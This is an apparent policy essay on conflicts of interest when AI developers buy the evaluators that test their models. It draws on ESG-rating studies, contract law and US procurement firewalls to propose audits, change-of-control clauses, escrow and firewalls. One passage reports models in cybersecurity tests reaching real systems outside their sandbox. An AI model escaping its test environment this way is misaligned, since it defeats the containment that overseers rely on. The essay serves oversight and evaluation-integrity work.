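In 2019, Moody's agreed to buy a majority stake in Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought the rating arm of RobecoSAM. Both acquired businesses rated companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks. ESG raters earn most of their fees from investors, but credit rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P charge the companies they rate. After the purchases, each ESG rater therefore had a parent that earned fees from many of the companies the ESG rater judged.

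Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, studied more than 25,000 ratings from before and after these deals, using three other ESG raters as a benchmark. Ratings of the parents' existing clients rose by 17.16% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. If one standard deviation were 10 points, that would be a rise of about 1.7 points. The rise was larger for clients that did more business with the parent. It was smaller for clients that published clearer ESG information, possibly because outsiders could more easily detect an inflated score. The ratings also became worse at predicting later ESG news, which is evidence against the idea that the parents had passed on useful knowledge about their clients.

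Accenture's ownership of Faculty creates a similar incentive. A developer that buys an evaluator has a stronger interest in the result than a parent company that wants to keep a client, though readers can see that interest more easily. An effect of this size would matter little for a model far ahead of its competitors, but it could reverse the ranking of two models with close scores or move a model across a safety threshold.

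Li and colleagues left open how the ratings had risen. Staff might have used their discretion in individual cases, or managers might have changed the method in a way that suited clients. Methods can also change for ordinary reasons after a purchase. The data company MSCI acquired the ESG rater KLD in 2010 and then replaced general indicators with industry-specific ones. According to Esade's *ESG ratings shape markets*, this raised some companies' ratings and lowered others' although the companies had done nothing different. Someone who simply compared ratings before and after the purchase could mistake such a change for favouritism.

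Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, followed companies that came to share a large shareholder with the ESG rater KLD because KLD's own shareholders had changed. KLD then raised these companies' ratings, while other agencies left theirs unchanged. Companies that started with high ratings under a shared owner later performed worse on ESG measures, so the ratings were probably too generous.

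Tang and colleagues also found modest evidence that part of the increase came from companies learning, through the shared owner, how KLD calculated its ratings, especially the less important parts. That knowledge would let companies score better without improving much. The researchers did not claim to know which mechanism mattered most, and they warned that their study covers one rater over a short period. The same could happen in AI if a developer's engineers learned which answers score well on a subsidiary's tests. The developer's models would then score higher even if the evaluator marked every answer honestly.

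### Film critics who did not favour their owners' films

*Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?* (DellaVigna and Hermle, 2017) examined film reviews in outlets owned by News Corp and Time Warner, which also owned film studios. News Corp's outlets rated films from its own studio, 20th Century Fox, higher than other studios' films, but their critics might have liked the kind of film Fox made. The difference disappeared when the researchers used viewers' online ratings to match films that appealed to similar tastes. The results ruled out a bias as small as one extra star, out of four, in every thirteen films.

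They also found no sign that outlets chose which films to review to help their owners. An earlier draft had reported such a bias at CNN.com and *Time*, both owned by Time Warner, as Good Authority noted at the time. The published result came from a better comparison, and the change shows how easily a study of this kind can find bias where there is none.

The researchers suggest that the outlets valued their reputations, that the media groups' structure may have protected critics, and that a biased review would have earned the owner little. AI evaluators also depend on their reputations, but the last explanation fits them less well, because a favourable result can help a developer win a large contract or release a model sooner. In addition, few evaluators have deep access to unreleased models, whereas a film usually has many critics and anyone can see it and disagree with them.

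A false alarm like the one over Fox films could also occur in AI. A developer may buy an evaluator because the developer's models already do well on its tests. High scores after the purchase would then not show whether the new owner had influenced the findings.

### A test for AI evaluators

None of these studies covers an AI evaluator, and the main deals date only from 2025 and 2026. But researchers could adapt the Moody's method by collecting the scores that the acquired evaluator and one the deal did not affect gave to the acquirer's models and to its rivals' models, before and after the purchase. All the numbers below are invented.

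| Evaluator and period | Acquirer's models (average score) | Rivals' models (average score) | Acquirer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired evaluator, before the deal | 62 | 64 | −2 |
| Acquired evaluator, after the deal | 75 | 72 | +3 |
| Unaffected evaluator, before the deal | 58 | 61 | −3 |
| Unaffected evaluator, after the deal | 68 | 70 | −2 |

At the acquired evaluator, the acquirer's scores rise by 13 points. Most of that is general progress or easier tests, because rivals' scores also rise by 8, so the acquirer has gained 5 points on them. Some of this gain may be real, and the unaffected evaluator helps to show how much. The acquirer gains only 1 point on its rivals there, so the other 4 points appear only at the evaluator it bought.

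That 4-point advantage could come from lenient marking, a change of method or the developer's new knowledge of the tests. To separate these causes, researchers could have outsiders re-mark stored answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the advantage remained, they could run the same models on new questions that the acquirer had never seen. An advantage that disappeared on the new questions would suggest that the developer had learned the old test.

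The calculation assumes that, without the deal, the acquirer's lead would have changed by the same amount at both evaluators. Researchers can check this against several earlier periods. The two evaluators' scales must also be comparable, because when all models approach the maximum score on one evaluator's test, the differences between them shrink regardless of who owns that evaluator.

A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities usually favours the developer, and an evaluator can produce one by making less effort to draw out what a model can do. If the acquired evaluator suddenly found the acquirer's models less capable of writing malicious software, and other evaluators did not, researchers would have to find out whether the acquired evaluator had tried as hard as before.

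The small number of models is a serious limit. Kedia and colleagues had thousands of bonds, while a developer may release only a few major models a year. Suppose the acquirer released four models before the deal and four after it, and the difference between its leads at the two evaluators had a standard deviation of 5 points across models. The 95% confidence interval around the 4-point estimate would run from about −5 to +13, so the data would be compatible with no bias. Researchers would need about 25 models from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a true bias of 4 points. The evaluator might have new managers, new tests and another owner by the time a developer had released that many.

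Evaluators also have to replace test questions that leak, so a score of 62 on last year's questions and a score of 75 on this year's may not be comparable. Running the older models on the new questions would solve this, if the developers still offer those models and allow the tests. Evaluators could also keep a small secret set of questions unchanged for years, though each use increases the risk of a leak.

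The comparison group may change too, because rivals that distrust the new owner may stop submitting models. Those that stay may be the ones with the least to fear from its tests. The other evaluator could also become more lenient to attract the developers that left, which would make the acquired evaluator look stricter than it is.

### Bias in what gets tested and published

An evaluator can give a biased overall picture by publishing only some of its scores, even if every score is correct. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an evaluator tests five of its owner's models and they score 60, 66, 70, 74 and 80, an average of 70. If the evaluator publishes only the top three, the average rises to almost 75, and an outsider who repeated those three tests would find nothing wrong. The same can happen when a developer decides which results to release, as Scale's agreement with the US AI Safety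 Institute allowed.

If an owner closes a benchmark on which its models do badly, the table of scores contains no suspicious number, because it no longer includes that test. Delay is even harder to detect from scores. An evaluator might report a weakness in a model's safeguards to customers two months after the model's release, when many of them have already signed contracts. If the evaluator eventually publishes the full result, comparing scores will reveal no bias.

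Researchers can measure some of an owner's influence if they have a dated list of the tests the evaluator planned, made before anyone saw the results, and a record of when each test ended and what the evaluator published. They could then compare how often the evaluator dropped tests of the owner's models and of rivals' models, and how long it took to publish bad results for each group. The 71-day delay at Moody's was discovered because S&P had published the same downgrade. Other evaluators may not have had access to a given AI model, so there may be no second publication date to compare.

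Embedded assessments are the hardest to study this way, since their main product is often a written judgement about one company. When an evaluator decides whether to call a safeguard "adequate" or "adequate for now", there is no score to compare. Researchers could compare successive drafts and record which criticisms disappeared after the owner or the developer had read them, but they would need documents that evaluators normally keep confidential.

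## Termination and other contract rights on a change of control

An owner's influence can be very hard to detect in an evaluator's results, so some people who rely on an evaluator will want the option to leave when someone buys it. A change-of-control clause can provide that option. It defines which events count as a change in who directs the evaluator and what the other party may then do, such as end the contract, stop sharing information or demand its data back.

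### OpenAI and Cursor

Most evaluation contracts are private, but a dispute in August 2026 showed how a right to terminate on a change of control works elsewhere in the AI industry. Cursor is a coding tool that offers models from several developers. SpaceX, which had merged with the developer xAI in February, completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on August 14, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control.

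OpenAI proposed to stop supplying its models on November 12, 90 days after the purchase closed, and said this was the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then, it would keep supplying existing models but withhold new ones. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and accused Elon Musk's companies of breaking contracts in the past.

Cursor could choose an earlier end date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. Programmers could keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts or a cloud service such as Microsoft Azure, so cancelling the contract did not fully separate the two products.

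Cursor is not an evaluator, and it offered models that OpenAI also sold elsewhere. A developer that shows an evaluator its unreleased models has more to lose if a competitor buys that evaluator.

### Who would use such a right

A developer would use a right to terminate to protect its secrets if its evaluator were acquired. Most outside testing is voluntary, so the developer can often just decline to submit its next model. The right matters more when a contract commits the developer to keep providing access, as an embedded assessment might, or when the evaluator already holds material that the developer wants back.

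A government agency that cancels its contract with an evaluator still needs the tests to continue. For example, if the US AI Safety Institute had cancelled its agreement with Scale AI after Meta's investment, it would have lost its first outside evaluator. An agency may therefore prefer a contract that lets it either leave or stay on stricter terms, with help moving the work to another evaluator if it leaves.

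If the evaluator's new owner sold one of the models being compared, a business customer, such as a bank that had built a private benchmark from its own code, would want the code returned and any prepaid fees refunded.

People who write held-out test questions for an evaluator also need a right to withdraw them if a developer buys the evaluator, before the developer's staff can see them. Otherwise the developer could train its models on the questions, and deleting the files afterwards would not undo the training.

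These rights do little to protect an evaluator's independence when the buyer is the client being evaluated. Only the developer and the evaluator are parties to that contract. The developer has no reason to end it now that it controls its own examiner, and the evaluator's managers answer to the developer. The readers of the evaluations who lose most have no contract to end. The evaluator's other customers can end their own contracts, but they cannot end the developer's contract or stop the developer from citing the results. An automatic termination clause would not help much either, because the two companies could agree to delete it.

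### Why a ban on assignment may miss a merger

Many commercial contracts forbid a party to assign its rights (transfer them to someone else) without the other party's consent. Such a ban may not protect a developer if a rival buys the evaluator. A dispute between Meso Scale Diagnostics and the drug company Roche shows why. It came before a court in Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated.

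The case concerned patents on medical testing technology. A company called BioVeris owned the patents, and Meso claimed rights in the same technology. In 2003, Meso, Roche and others had signed an agreement under which no party could assign its rights, "by operation of law or otherwise", without the others' written consent. A transfer by operation of law happens under a legal rule, without anyone signing the property over.

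In 2007, Roche agreed to buy BioVeris for about $600 million without Meso's consent. It used a reverse triangular merger, in which a new Roche subsidiary, Lili Acquisition, merged into BioVeris. BioVeris's shareholders received cash for their shares, and Roche became the sole owner of BioVeris, which remained the same legal company with the same patents and contracts.

Parsons (2013), the judge in *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH*, rejected Meso's argument that the merger had assigned BioVeris's rights to Roche. Under Delaware's merger statute, the property of the companies that disappear passes to the company that survives. He reasoned that BioVeris had survived, so its property had not passed to anyone. Delaware courts had also long held that selling a company's shares does not assign the company's contracts, and he saw no reason to treat a merger with the same effect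 differently.

Meso replied that Roche had in substance acquired the patents. But Delaware courts apply the rules for the legal form the parties chose, even if another form would have had the same result and required consent. Parsons wrote that Meso "could have negotiated for" a change-of-control provision but had not.

A buyer can also use a forward triangular merger, in which the target merges into the buyer's subsidiary and ceases to exist. The target's contracts then do pass to another company, but Parsons described two earlier Delaware cases where courts found such contracts ambiguous and did not require consent, partly because the merger had not harmed the other party. A developer could argue that a rival's purchase of its evaluator does cause harm, but it would have to win that argument in court after the rival had taken over.

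The ruling interprets one clause under Delaware law. In *SQL Solutions v. Oracle* (1991), a federal court in California had treated a reverse triangular merger as a transfer. Under the California decisions behind that case, the answer depends on whether a change of ownership affects the interests that the ban was meant to protect. Parsons declined to follow this approach, but several leading AI developers have their headquarters in California and may choose its law for their contracts. The Delaware Supreme Court's order in *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC* (2015) later upheld the final judgment in the case, but it relied on a June 2014 opinion, not the 2013 ruling about the merger. The law firm Morgan Lewis wrote that the 2013 decision underscores the limitations of non-assignment clauses. In either state, a party that wants a right when ownership changes should ask for one in plain terms.

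The 2003 agreements also barred Roche from bidding for BioVeris for four years. BioVeris could waive this ban on its own, and its chief executive did so after three. An evaluator's promise never to sell to a developer has the same weakness if the evaluator's managers can waive it.

### What counts as a change of control

The simplest test of control is a share of the votes. Someone with more than half can normally choose the directors, and the company's records show who holds the votes. The test misses non-voting shares, and it can also miss an investor who dominates with 30% of the votes because hundreds of small shareholders hold the rest.

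Some definitions of a change of control also count board seats, because a director sees confidential papers and takes part in major decisions. A clause that counted only the seats an investor has a right to fill would have missed Alexandr Wang, who was to stay on Scale's board while working for Meta. Counting every director the investor employs would avoid this.

Definitions of a change of control can also cover economic interests, such as non-voting shares, loans that convert into shares, or a right to part of the evaluator's revenue. An investor who receives half the profits has a reason to care about the results even without a vote.

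An option to buy a company can give its holder influence long before a purchase. In April 2026, Cursor and SpaceX announced a partnership that gave SpaceX the option to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion break-up fee, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. When SpaceX agreed to the purchase in June, it said the two companies had been training a model together for the past few months (Fortune, 2026). A definition of change of control that applied only once the deal closed would not have covered this period. An evaluator's contract could require notice as soon as a developer obtains an option, even if the right to terminate begins later.

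A buyer could purchase an evaluator's test sets and software without changing who owns the company. The definition of "change of control" should therefore cover a sale of the assets that the evaluator needs for its work.

To cover licence-and-hire deals, a contract needs a clause triggered by staff departures. The clause can name the evaluator's key staff and set a threshold, such as two of five leaving for the same developer within six months, to distinguish a developer hiring away the team from ordinary resignations. This is also one of the few tests that would work for a nonprofit like METR, which has no shares to sell. Another would be a change in who appoints the nonprofit's directors.

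Control can also change further up the ownership chain. If SpaceX had owned an evaluator in January 2026, its merger with xAI the next month would have put the evaluator in the same group as a developer without changing the evaluator's direct owner. A clause triggered only by a change of direct owner would not have applied.

Broad definitions of a change of control can make it risky for evaluators to raise the money they need. If any new board seat let every customer leave, a startup like Vals AI could put its contracts at risk each time it took investment. The clause could instead set different thresholds for different acquirers. For instance, it might cover any stake held by a developer, a stake above 25% held by an investor that also owns part of a developer, and only a majority stake held by anyone else.

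### Three definitions applied to three deals

The table applies three possible definitions to three common kinds of deal. Under definition A, control changes when someone acquires more than 50% of the votes. Under B, it changes when someone acquires more than 25% of the shares of any kind, or a board seat. Under C, it changes when the evaluator loses named staff or grants an exclusive licence to its technology.

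| Deal | A: over 50% of votes | B: over 25% of any shares, or a board seat | C: loss of named staff, or an exclusive licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full purchase | Yes | Yes | Only if named staff leave or the evaluator grants an exclusive licence |
| 49% non-voting stake | No | Yes | Only if named staff leave or the evaluator grants an exclusive licence |
| Licence-and-hire deal | No | No | Yes, if the buyer hires named staff or its licence is exclusive |

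Definition A covers only the full purchase. Definition B also covers a stake like Meta's 49% non-voting stake in Scale, but only because it counts shares of any kind. A threshold of "25% of the voting shares" would exclude that stake. Definition C would also have applied to the Scale deal if the contract had named Wang.

Only Definition C covers a licence-and-hire deal, though much depends on its wording. *New AI deal*, by Griffith and Metz, described several such deals from 2024. Microsoft paid Inflection more than $650 million and hired almost all of its employees. Google agreed to pay Character.AI $3 billion for a licence and hired about 20% of its staff, including both founders. A clause that applied only when half the workforce left would have covered Inflection but not Character.AI, whereas one that applied when named staff left would have covered both if the founders were named. A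 clause that applied only to exclusive licences would be easy to avoid, because a buyer that has hired the key staff may not need exclusivity.

The Character.AI deal also shows how definition B can apply by accident. About $2.5 billion of Google's money was to buy out the company's shareholders, including a founder who owned 30% to 40%. When a company buys back and cancels shares, the remaining shareholders own a larger percentage. If it cancelled 45 of every 100 shares, an employee who had held 15% would own 27%. A customer could terminate its contract because of that employee's stake, even though Google held no shares.

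Definition C alone would not cover a full purchase in which the buyer kept everyone in their jobs. A customer that wants protection against all three deals therefore needs definitions B and C, joined by "or". Definition A adds nothing for these deals, but it would help if some shares carried extra votes, so that a buyer could gain a majority of votes with a quarter of the shares or less.

### Notice, consent and suspension

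The customer also needs timely notice of the deal. Notice before signing gives the longest warning, but buyers usually want secrecy, and a developer that learned of the talks might make its own bid. Notice after closing may come too late to keep files from the new owner. A workable compromise is notice on the day of signing, with a ban on giving the buyer any customer's confidential material until that customer has decided whether to stay. The ban should begin before signing, because bidders normally inspect a company's records before they commit. BioVeris and Roche signed on April 4, 2007 and closed on June 26, so a customer told at signing would have had almost 12 weeks to decide before the deal closed.

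The customer has to rely on the evaluator to disclose a change of control, since outsiders often cannot see who owns shares in a private company. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar weakness in assessments triggered by a set event inside a developer, where the evaluator instead has to rely on the developer to report the event. The period for deciding whether to use a contract right should therefore start when the customer receives notice. If it started at closing, an evaluator could keep quiet about a new shareholder until the customer's right had expired.

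Some contracts require the customer's consent to the deal, but the evaluator's shareholders can usually sell their shares without it because the contract binds the evaluator, not its shareholders. The customer would then have a claim for breach, but the buyer would still own the evaluator. Holders of consent rights can also demand payment for their consent. In the *Meso* case, Roche contended that Meso's founder had obtained $37.5 million for a consent in 2003, though Meso gave a different account of the negotiations. A developer with a consent right could use it to obstruct a competitor's purchase of the evaluator for reasons unrelated to protecting the developer's own secrets.

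The contract can allow the developer to suspend the evaluator's access between notice and a final decision. OpenAI did something similar when it withheld future models from Cursor and kept supplying the existing ones. A developer could let an evaluator finish testing the models it already has and hold back the next one. The developer could also abuse this power to halt an assessment that was going badly. A time limit on the suspension would reduce that risk, as would letting the evaluator announce the suspension and publish the developer's reasons.

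### Data, unfinished work and finished findings

When the contract ends, a developer will want the evaluator to give up its access to models and return or destroy the developer's confidential data. The contract should cover backups and copies held by subcontractors, and require a senior manager to certify the deletion. But the evaluator cannot return everything, because its staff remember what they saw, and a test written to exploit one model's weakness reveals that weakness to anyone who reads it.

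Complete deletion can also destroy evidence needed later. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, according to a column in SC Media. OpenAI disclosed a similar problem in a test with the evaluator Irregular. Irregular later said that its customers' disclosures all traced to the same fault in one test scenario. An evaluator that discovers such a fault would struggle to identify the affected customers without records of past tests.

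The column proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of each test run, including the version of the test environment, its network rules and the settings of the model and its safeguards. A customer could then ask whether a fault discovered later had affected its tests. After a sale, a neutral custodian could hold these records in escrow, under agreed rules on who may see them and when. This would prevent the new owner from browsing the records and the developer from having them destroyed.

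Before the buyer gets access to the evaluator's systems, the evaluator should return each contributor's test questions and delete its own copies. If the buyer's staff have already seen the questions, the contributor should at least be told, so that nobody keeps using them to test the buyer's models.

Customers also need time to find a replacement. In September 2007, less than three months after the merger, BioVeris told customers that it was discontinuing certain products and that they would have to plan a move to another supplier or technology. Roche closed the company's research and development plant that autumn and gave every employee a leaving date. BioVeris kept the patents, which Parsons found were Roche's sole objective. A developer that bought an evaluator for its staff or test sets might have just as little interest in the evaluator's customers.

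A transition clause can require the evaluator to complete open assessments and help a successor for a fixed period. That period may need to be long, because the successor would have to learn the developer's systems. Charnock and colleagues report that METR considered some of the weaknesses it found in Anthropic's monitoring "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Few organisations can do this work, so the best candidates may have no staff to spare. The developer under assessment should not choose the successor alone, since it could pick a more lenient evaluator.

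The right to publish finished findings should survive the end of the contract. Otherwise a developer could block a critical report by ending the contract when the evaluator changes owners. Charnock and colleagues discuss an optional exit clause that would let a developer block the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. Such a clause could defeat the right to publish even without an acquisition.

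A right to publish that survives the acquisition is not enough if the new owner does not want the findings published, because the evaluator's managers can decide not to use it. The contract could instead require the evaluator to publish by a fixed date, with redactions for security, and let someone outside both companies enforce this. The evaluator could also deposit the finished report with a custodian before the deal closes.

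### Terms for embedded assessments

In section 3.5 of their September 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators agree on the terms of an embedded assessment in advance. Their proposed terms cover access, the handling of information, independence and legal protection. None addresses a change in the evaluator's ownership, although such a change would affect all four areas.

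One proposal would give evaluators as much access as the developer's own senior staff who do similar work, and a procedure for requesting more. These terms would be dangerous if a competitor bought the evaluator during an evaluation, because the competitor's new employees would be working inside the developer with nearly the same access as its staff. The developer would need a right to stop new access immediately.

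The proposed rules on information already provide some protection. Evaluators could work on developer-managed devices and take few or no copies offsite, so a competitor that bought the evaluator would acquire little beyond what the staff remembered. But the developer would then hold most of the evidence for findings that criticise it, and Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine the assessment. Escrow, which they mention as one way to handle the notes, would work well here because neither the developer nor the new owner would control them.

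To be independent, they say, evaluators should at least keep editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts, and avoid significant commercial ties with the developers they assess. If a contract required this, a purchase by the developer under assessment would breach it even without a change-of-control clause. But only the developer that had just bought the evaluator could enforce the contract. A purchase by a competing developer might not be a breach unless the evaluator also assessed that competitor.

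The legal terms could include a safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. The promise should continue after termination and cover staff who have since left. Otherwise, the developer might threaten to sue people over tests it had approved, now that they work for its competitor.

The contract for an embedded assessment could require the evaluator to report, within two working days, any stake, option or job offers from another developer that met agreed thresholds. The developer could then withhold new systems and documents for up to 30 days while it decided whether to continue. Meanwhile, the assessors could keep working in the developer's offices, analysing the evidence they already had. If the developer ended the contract, a custodian would take the notes, and the evaluator would still have to publish what it had finished.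 The same duties would apply if the developer under assessment bought the evaluator, and a government body or another outsider would be able to enforce them.

The proposal in the SC Media column focuses on faults in test environments and includes no ownership clause. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, publishes the principles it follows in every assessment. They build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A new owner could rewrite these principles, so customers who rely on them should write them into the contract.

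### When the other developers leave

Termination protects a developer's secrets, but it can make the evaluator more dependent on its new owner. Suppose four developers each pay an evaluator $3 million a year. If one of them buys it and the other three end their contracts, the evaluator's income falls from $12 million to $3 million, and the owner's share of it rises from 25% to 100%. The evaluator also loses access to the other three developers' models. An evaluator that takes no fees would lose the same access but keep its income.

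Cursor had alternatives to OpenAI's models, which served only about 5% of its user traffic. Anthropic promised more computing power to support its own models on Cursor, and The Free Press Journal expected Cursor to rely more on xAI's models, which Cursor's new owner makes. An evaluator, however, cannot replace one developer's unreleased model with another's, because each assessment concerns a particular model.

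A termination right can also serve commercial ends. The research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor turned access to models into a "competitive instrument" and strengthened OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. OpenAI may have had sincere doubts about SpaceX and still have benefited from leaving. Similarly, a developer unhappy with an evaluator's findings could use a small change in ownership as a pretext to end the contract. Limiting the right to deals that involve competing developers would make this harder.

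Termination rights may deter a buyer that wants the evaluator's business, since an evaluator is worth less if its customers can leave. They would not have deterred Roche, which paid about $600 million for BioVeris, a company that had lost $27.9 million on revenue of $20.6 million the year before. Roche wanted the patents, and one of its witnesses testified that BioVeris's finances were not relevant. A developer that wants an evaluator's researchers might even prefer to have no outside customers to serve.

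One remedy is a funded run-off period, during which the evaluator completes its existing work for outside customers but takes on nothing new from them. In the example above, the buyer could deposit six months of the three departing developers' fees, or $4.5 million, in an account it does not control. That is just over 1% of the $400 million at which investors valued Vals AI. The money would pay staff to finish assessments and hand them over, but staff could still leave, so part of it might have to go on retention bonuses. The departing developers would still be unwilling to share new models, so the run-off would mainly cover models the evaluator already had.

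Escrow would help a successor continue the work if a custodian held a current copy of the test questions, scoring rules and software, and released them when the sale closed. The successor would also need permission to use them, including from the people who wrote the questions. But the acquired evaluator's staff would still know the old questions and could pass them to their new colleagues, so the successor could rely on those questions only to test other developers' models. A reserve of questions that outside contributors had sent directly to the custodian would be more useful, because the evaluator's staff would never have seen them.

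Neither remedy helps if nobody can enforce it, and this problem is worst when a developer buys its own evaluator. The contract could therefore give rights to an outside beneficiary, such as a government testing institute, and forbid the two companies to change those rights without its consent. It would have to give these rights explicitly. In a second claim in the *Meso* case, Meso tried to enforce a licence that named only two other companies as parties and, with limited exceptions, gave no rights to anyone else. But a page after the signatures stated that Meso did "consent to and join in" the licences. Parsons, applying New York law, found the contract ambiguous and let the claim go to trial.

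That case did not end until June 2015, five years after Meso sued. Test questions and findings about AI models would be out of date long before such a case ended. An outside beneficiary would also find it hard to prove a financial loss, so the prospect of damages would do little to deter a breach. The contract could instead instruct the custodian to release the test sets and finished reports as soon as the companies announced the purchase, without waiting for a court to find a breach. It could also bar the developer from describing later results as independent, and let the beneficiary publish a correction if the developer did so.

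## Firewalls between the evaluator and its owner

When a competitor buys a developer's evaluator, a firewall should keep the developer's secrets from the new owner, which gives the developer a reason to stay even if it has the right to terminate the contract. A full firewall goes further than the promises Scale AI made after Meta's investment, and each of its parts stops a different kind of leak or pressure.

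### The parts of a firewall

An owner that runs the evaluator's email, file storage or login accounts can read almost anything, so the evaluator needs separate systems and administrators who work only for it. Access logs record who opened which file and when. If the owner's staff cannot edit them, the logs help an investigator trace a leak, though they don't prevent one.

A list of all staff who may see confidential material stops the owner from quietly adding its own people to a project. The list should also record departures, because an employee who transfers to the owner's training team remembers what a rival's model could do. A cooling-off period can keep such employees from working on competing models for a while.

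A manager who works for both the evaluator and its owner can pass information between them and give orders, which would defeat the other measures. A ban on shared managers should therefore include directors. Such a ban would have kept Alexandr Wang off Scale's board once he joined Meta.

Evaluators who hold the owner's shares, or whose bonuses depend on its profits, gain personally when its models do well. Paying them in cash based on the quality of their work removes that reward, but they still have an interest in keeping their jobs.

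The owner's engineers will have legitimate questions about tests of their models. A contact rule can require these questions to go in writing through one named person on each side. This stops casual requests to "look again" at a score from reaching the person who marks the answers. The owner should get no more contact with the evaluator, and see drafts no earlier, than any other developer whose models are being tested.

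When the owner tries to influence a result, staff should also be able to report it to someone outside the corporate group. If complaints go no further than the evaluator's chief executive, the owner can suppress them, because it can dismiss the chief executive.

Someone independent has to check that the firewall exists, because otherwise customers have only the companies' word for it. An outside auditor could sample the access logs, compare the staff list with the payroll and interview former employees. An oversight board can commission such checks, as one did at Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain.

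### Three kinds of conflict in US procurement law

US government agencies often hire one contractor to advise on or judge the work of others. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints from companies that lose bids for federal contracts, sorted the resulting conflicts of interest into three groups in *Protests of OCHAMPUS Contract Award for Managed Health Care* (1995), better known as the Aetna decision.

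Unequal access to information arises when a company learns something nonpublic under one government contract that could help it win another. The concern is unfair advantage rather than bias. Biased ground rules arise when a company helps set the terms of a contract, for example by writing the specifications, and could tilt them in its favour. Impaired objectivity arises when a company has to evaluate itself or a business it has ties to.

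A developer that owns an evaluator could create three kinds of conflict of interest. The developer would have unequal access to information if it could read a rival's test results. The ground rules could be biased if the evaluator helped a government write a test that the owner's models then had to pass. Scale AI's agreement to write tests with the US AI Safety Institute carried this risk once Meta had invested in Scale. The evaluator's objectivity would be impaired whenever it scored its owner's model.

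### Why a firewall did not help in the Aetna case

The evaluator in the Aetna case was Lewin, a consultancy that helped a military health agency assess bids for a contract worth more than $2.5 billion. In October 1992, Lewin told the agency that a group called Value Health would probably buy Lewin. Another Value Health company was to supply software to one of the bidders. The agency first replied that Lewin could resolve the conflict only by preventing the sale.

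About a month later, the agency accepted a plan from Value Health's lawyer that barred communication between the two sister companies. According to GAO, the agency's need for Lewin's help appears to have been a significant factor in that decision. The agency also said that Lewin would, where feasible, judge bids without knowing who had written them, and that agency staff would check Lewin's work closely. GAO found no sign that either had happened.

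The software was worth less than $3 million, but in 1994 a bidder called QualMed proposed to give another Value Health company a subcontract worth about $183 million. Value Health's lawyer adapted the old plan and left out the size of the subcontract. The lawyer wrote that Lewin and this sister company shared no officers, though they had the same corporate secretary. The lawyer also removed an earlier line about directors, and three of the four people on the two companies' boards sat on both. The agency's lawyer approved the plan without checking these facts.

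Officials regarded QualMed and another bidder as tied, and relied heavily on Lewin's judgement in choosing QualMed. When two losing bidders complained, GAO accepted that the firewall might have stopped leaks and kept pressure off Lewin's staff, and it had no evidence that the staff were biased. It still upheld the complaints and called such a wall "virtually irrelevant" to impaired objectivity.

A firewall can cure unequal access to information by keeping the information from the side that would gain an unfair advantage. But a ban on communication did not remove Lewin's own interest, since its judgement could still win or lose a large contract for its group. GAO treated the conflict as the organisation's, so the honesty of individual employees could not remove it. The complaining bidders also did not have to prove that the conflict had changed the result, because GAO presumes harm when a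 significant conflict is unresolved.

GAO left open the possibility that companies can mitigate impaired objectivity in other cases. In this one, it pointed to the value of the subcontract, Lewin's past influence at the agency and the largely subjective nature of the evaluation. AI evaluations vary in how subjective they are. A program can mark most coding problems, but an embedded assessor who decides whether a developer's monitoring is adequate relies on judgement, much as Lewin did.

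### Later decisions and the overhaul of the rules

GAO still distinguishes between these conflicts. In June 2024, it upheld a complaint about a contract to check data from the federal health insurance exchange. One subcontractor on the winning team already helped run the exchange. According to Crowell & Moring's *Agency Said Awardee Fully Mitigated OCI; GAO Says*, the team promised to keep that subcontractor's staff away from payment data they had produced and to supervise the checking strictly. The agency accepted this, but GAO found it unreasonable to rely on the firewall.

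A company may also promise a firewall and never set it up. PubKGroup, which summarises procurement disputes, describes a case in which Deloitte would in effect have advised an agency on Deloitte's own products. The contracting officer had relied on a proposed firewall, but GAO found no evidence in the record that anyone had implemented it.

Review by the customer can help. Two GAO decisions discussed in Inside Government Contracts' *A Tale of Two Impaired Objectivity Investigations* (2025) indicate that government sign-off can form part of a wider plan but generally doesn't cure impaired objectivity alone. A government institute that reruns a sample of an acquired evaluator's tests would therefore provide an outside check that a firewall lacks. It would need enough staff and model access to disagree with the evaluator, however. In the Aetna case, the agency had promised to check Lewin's work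 and then largely adopted it.

Giving all competitors the same information can also remedy unequal access, without a firewall. In a protest brought by Lockheed Martin, the agency had gathered information about an existing contract in a library open to all bidders, so that the company holding that contract would have no special advantage. An evaluator can similarly share its methods by giving every developer the same sample questions and scoring guide, but it can't share a rival's unreleased model.

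The US government began rewriting its procurement rules in 2025 but has so far kept the distinction. Schwabe's *Part 9* (2025), which compares the old and new texts, shows that the rewrite keeps every section on organisational conflicts, including the one on evaluation services. The official edition of *Subpart 9.5* that took effect on March 13, 2026 still contained the same rules. In June, the government formally proposed changes to 20 parts of the regulation, but Part 9 was not on the list in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*. The White House announced in *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026) that two more packages would cover the remaining parts.

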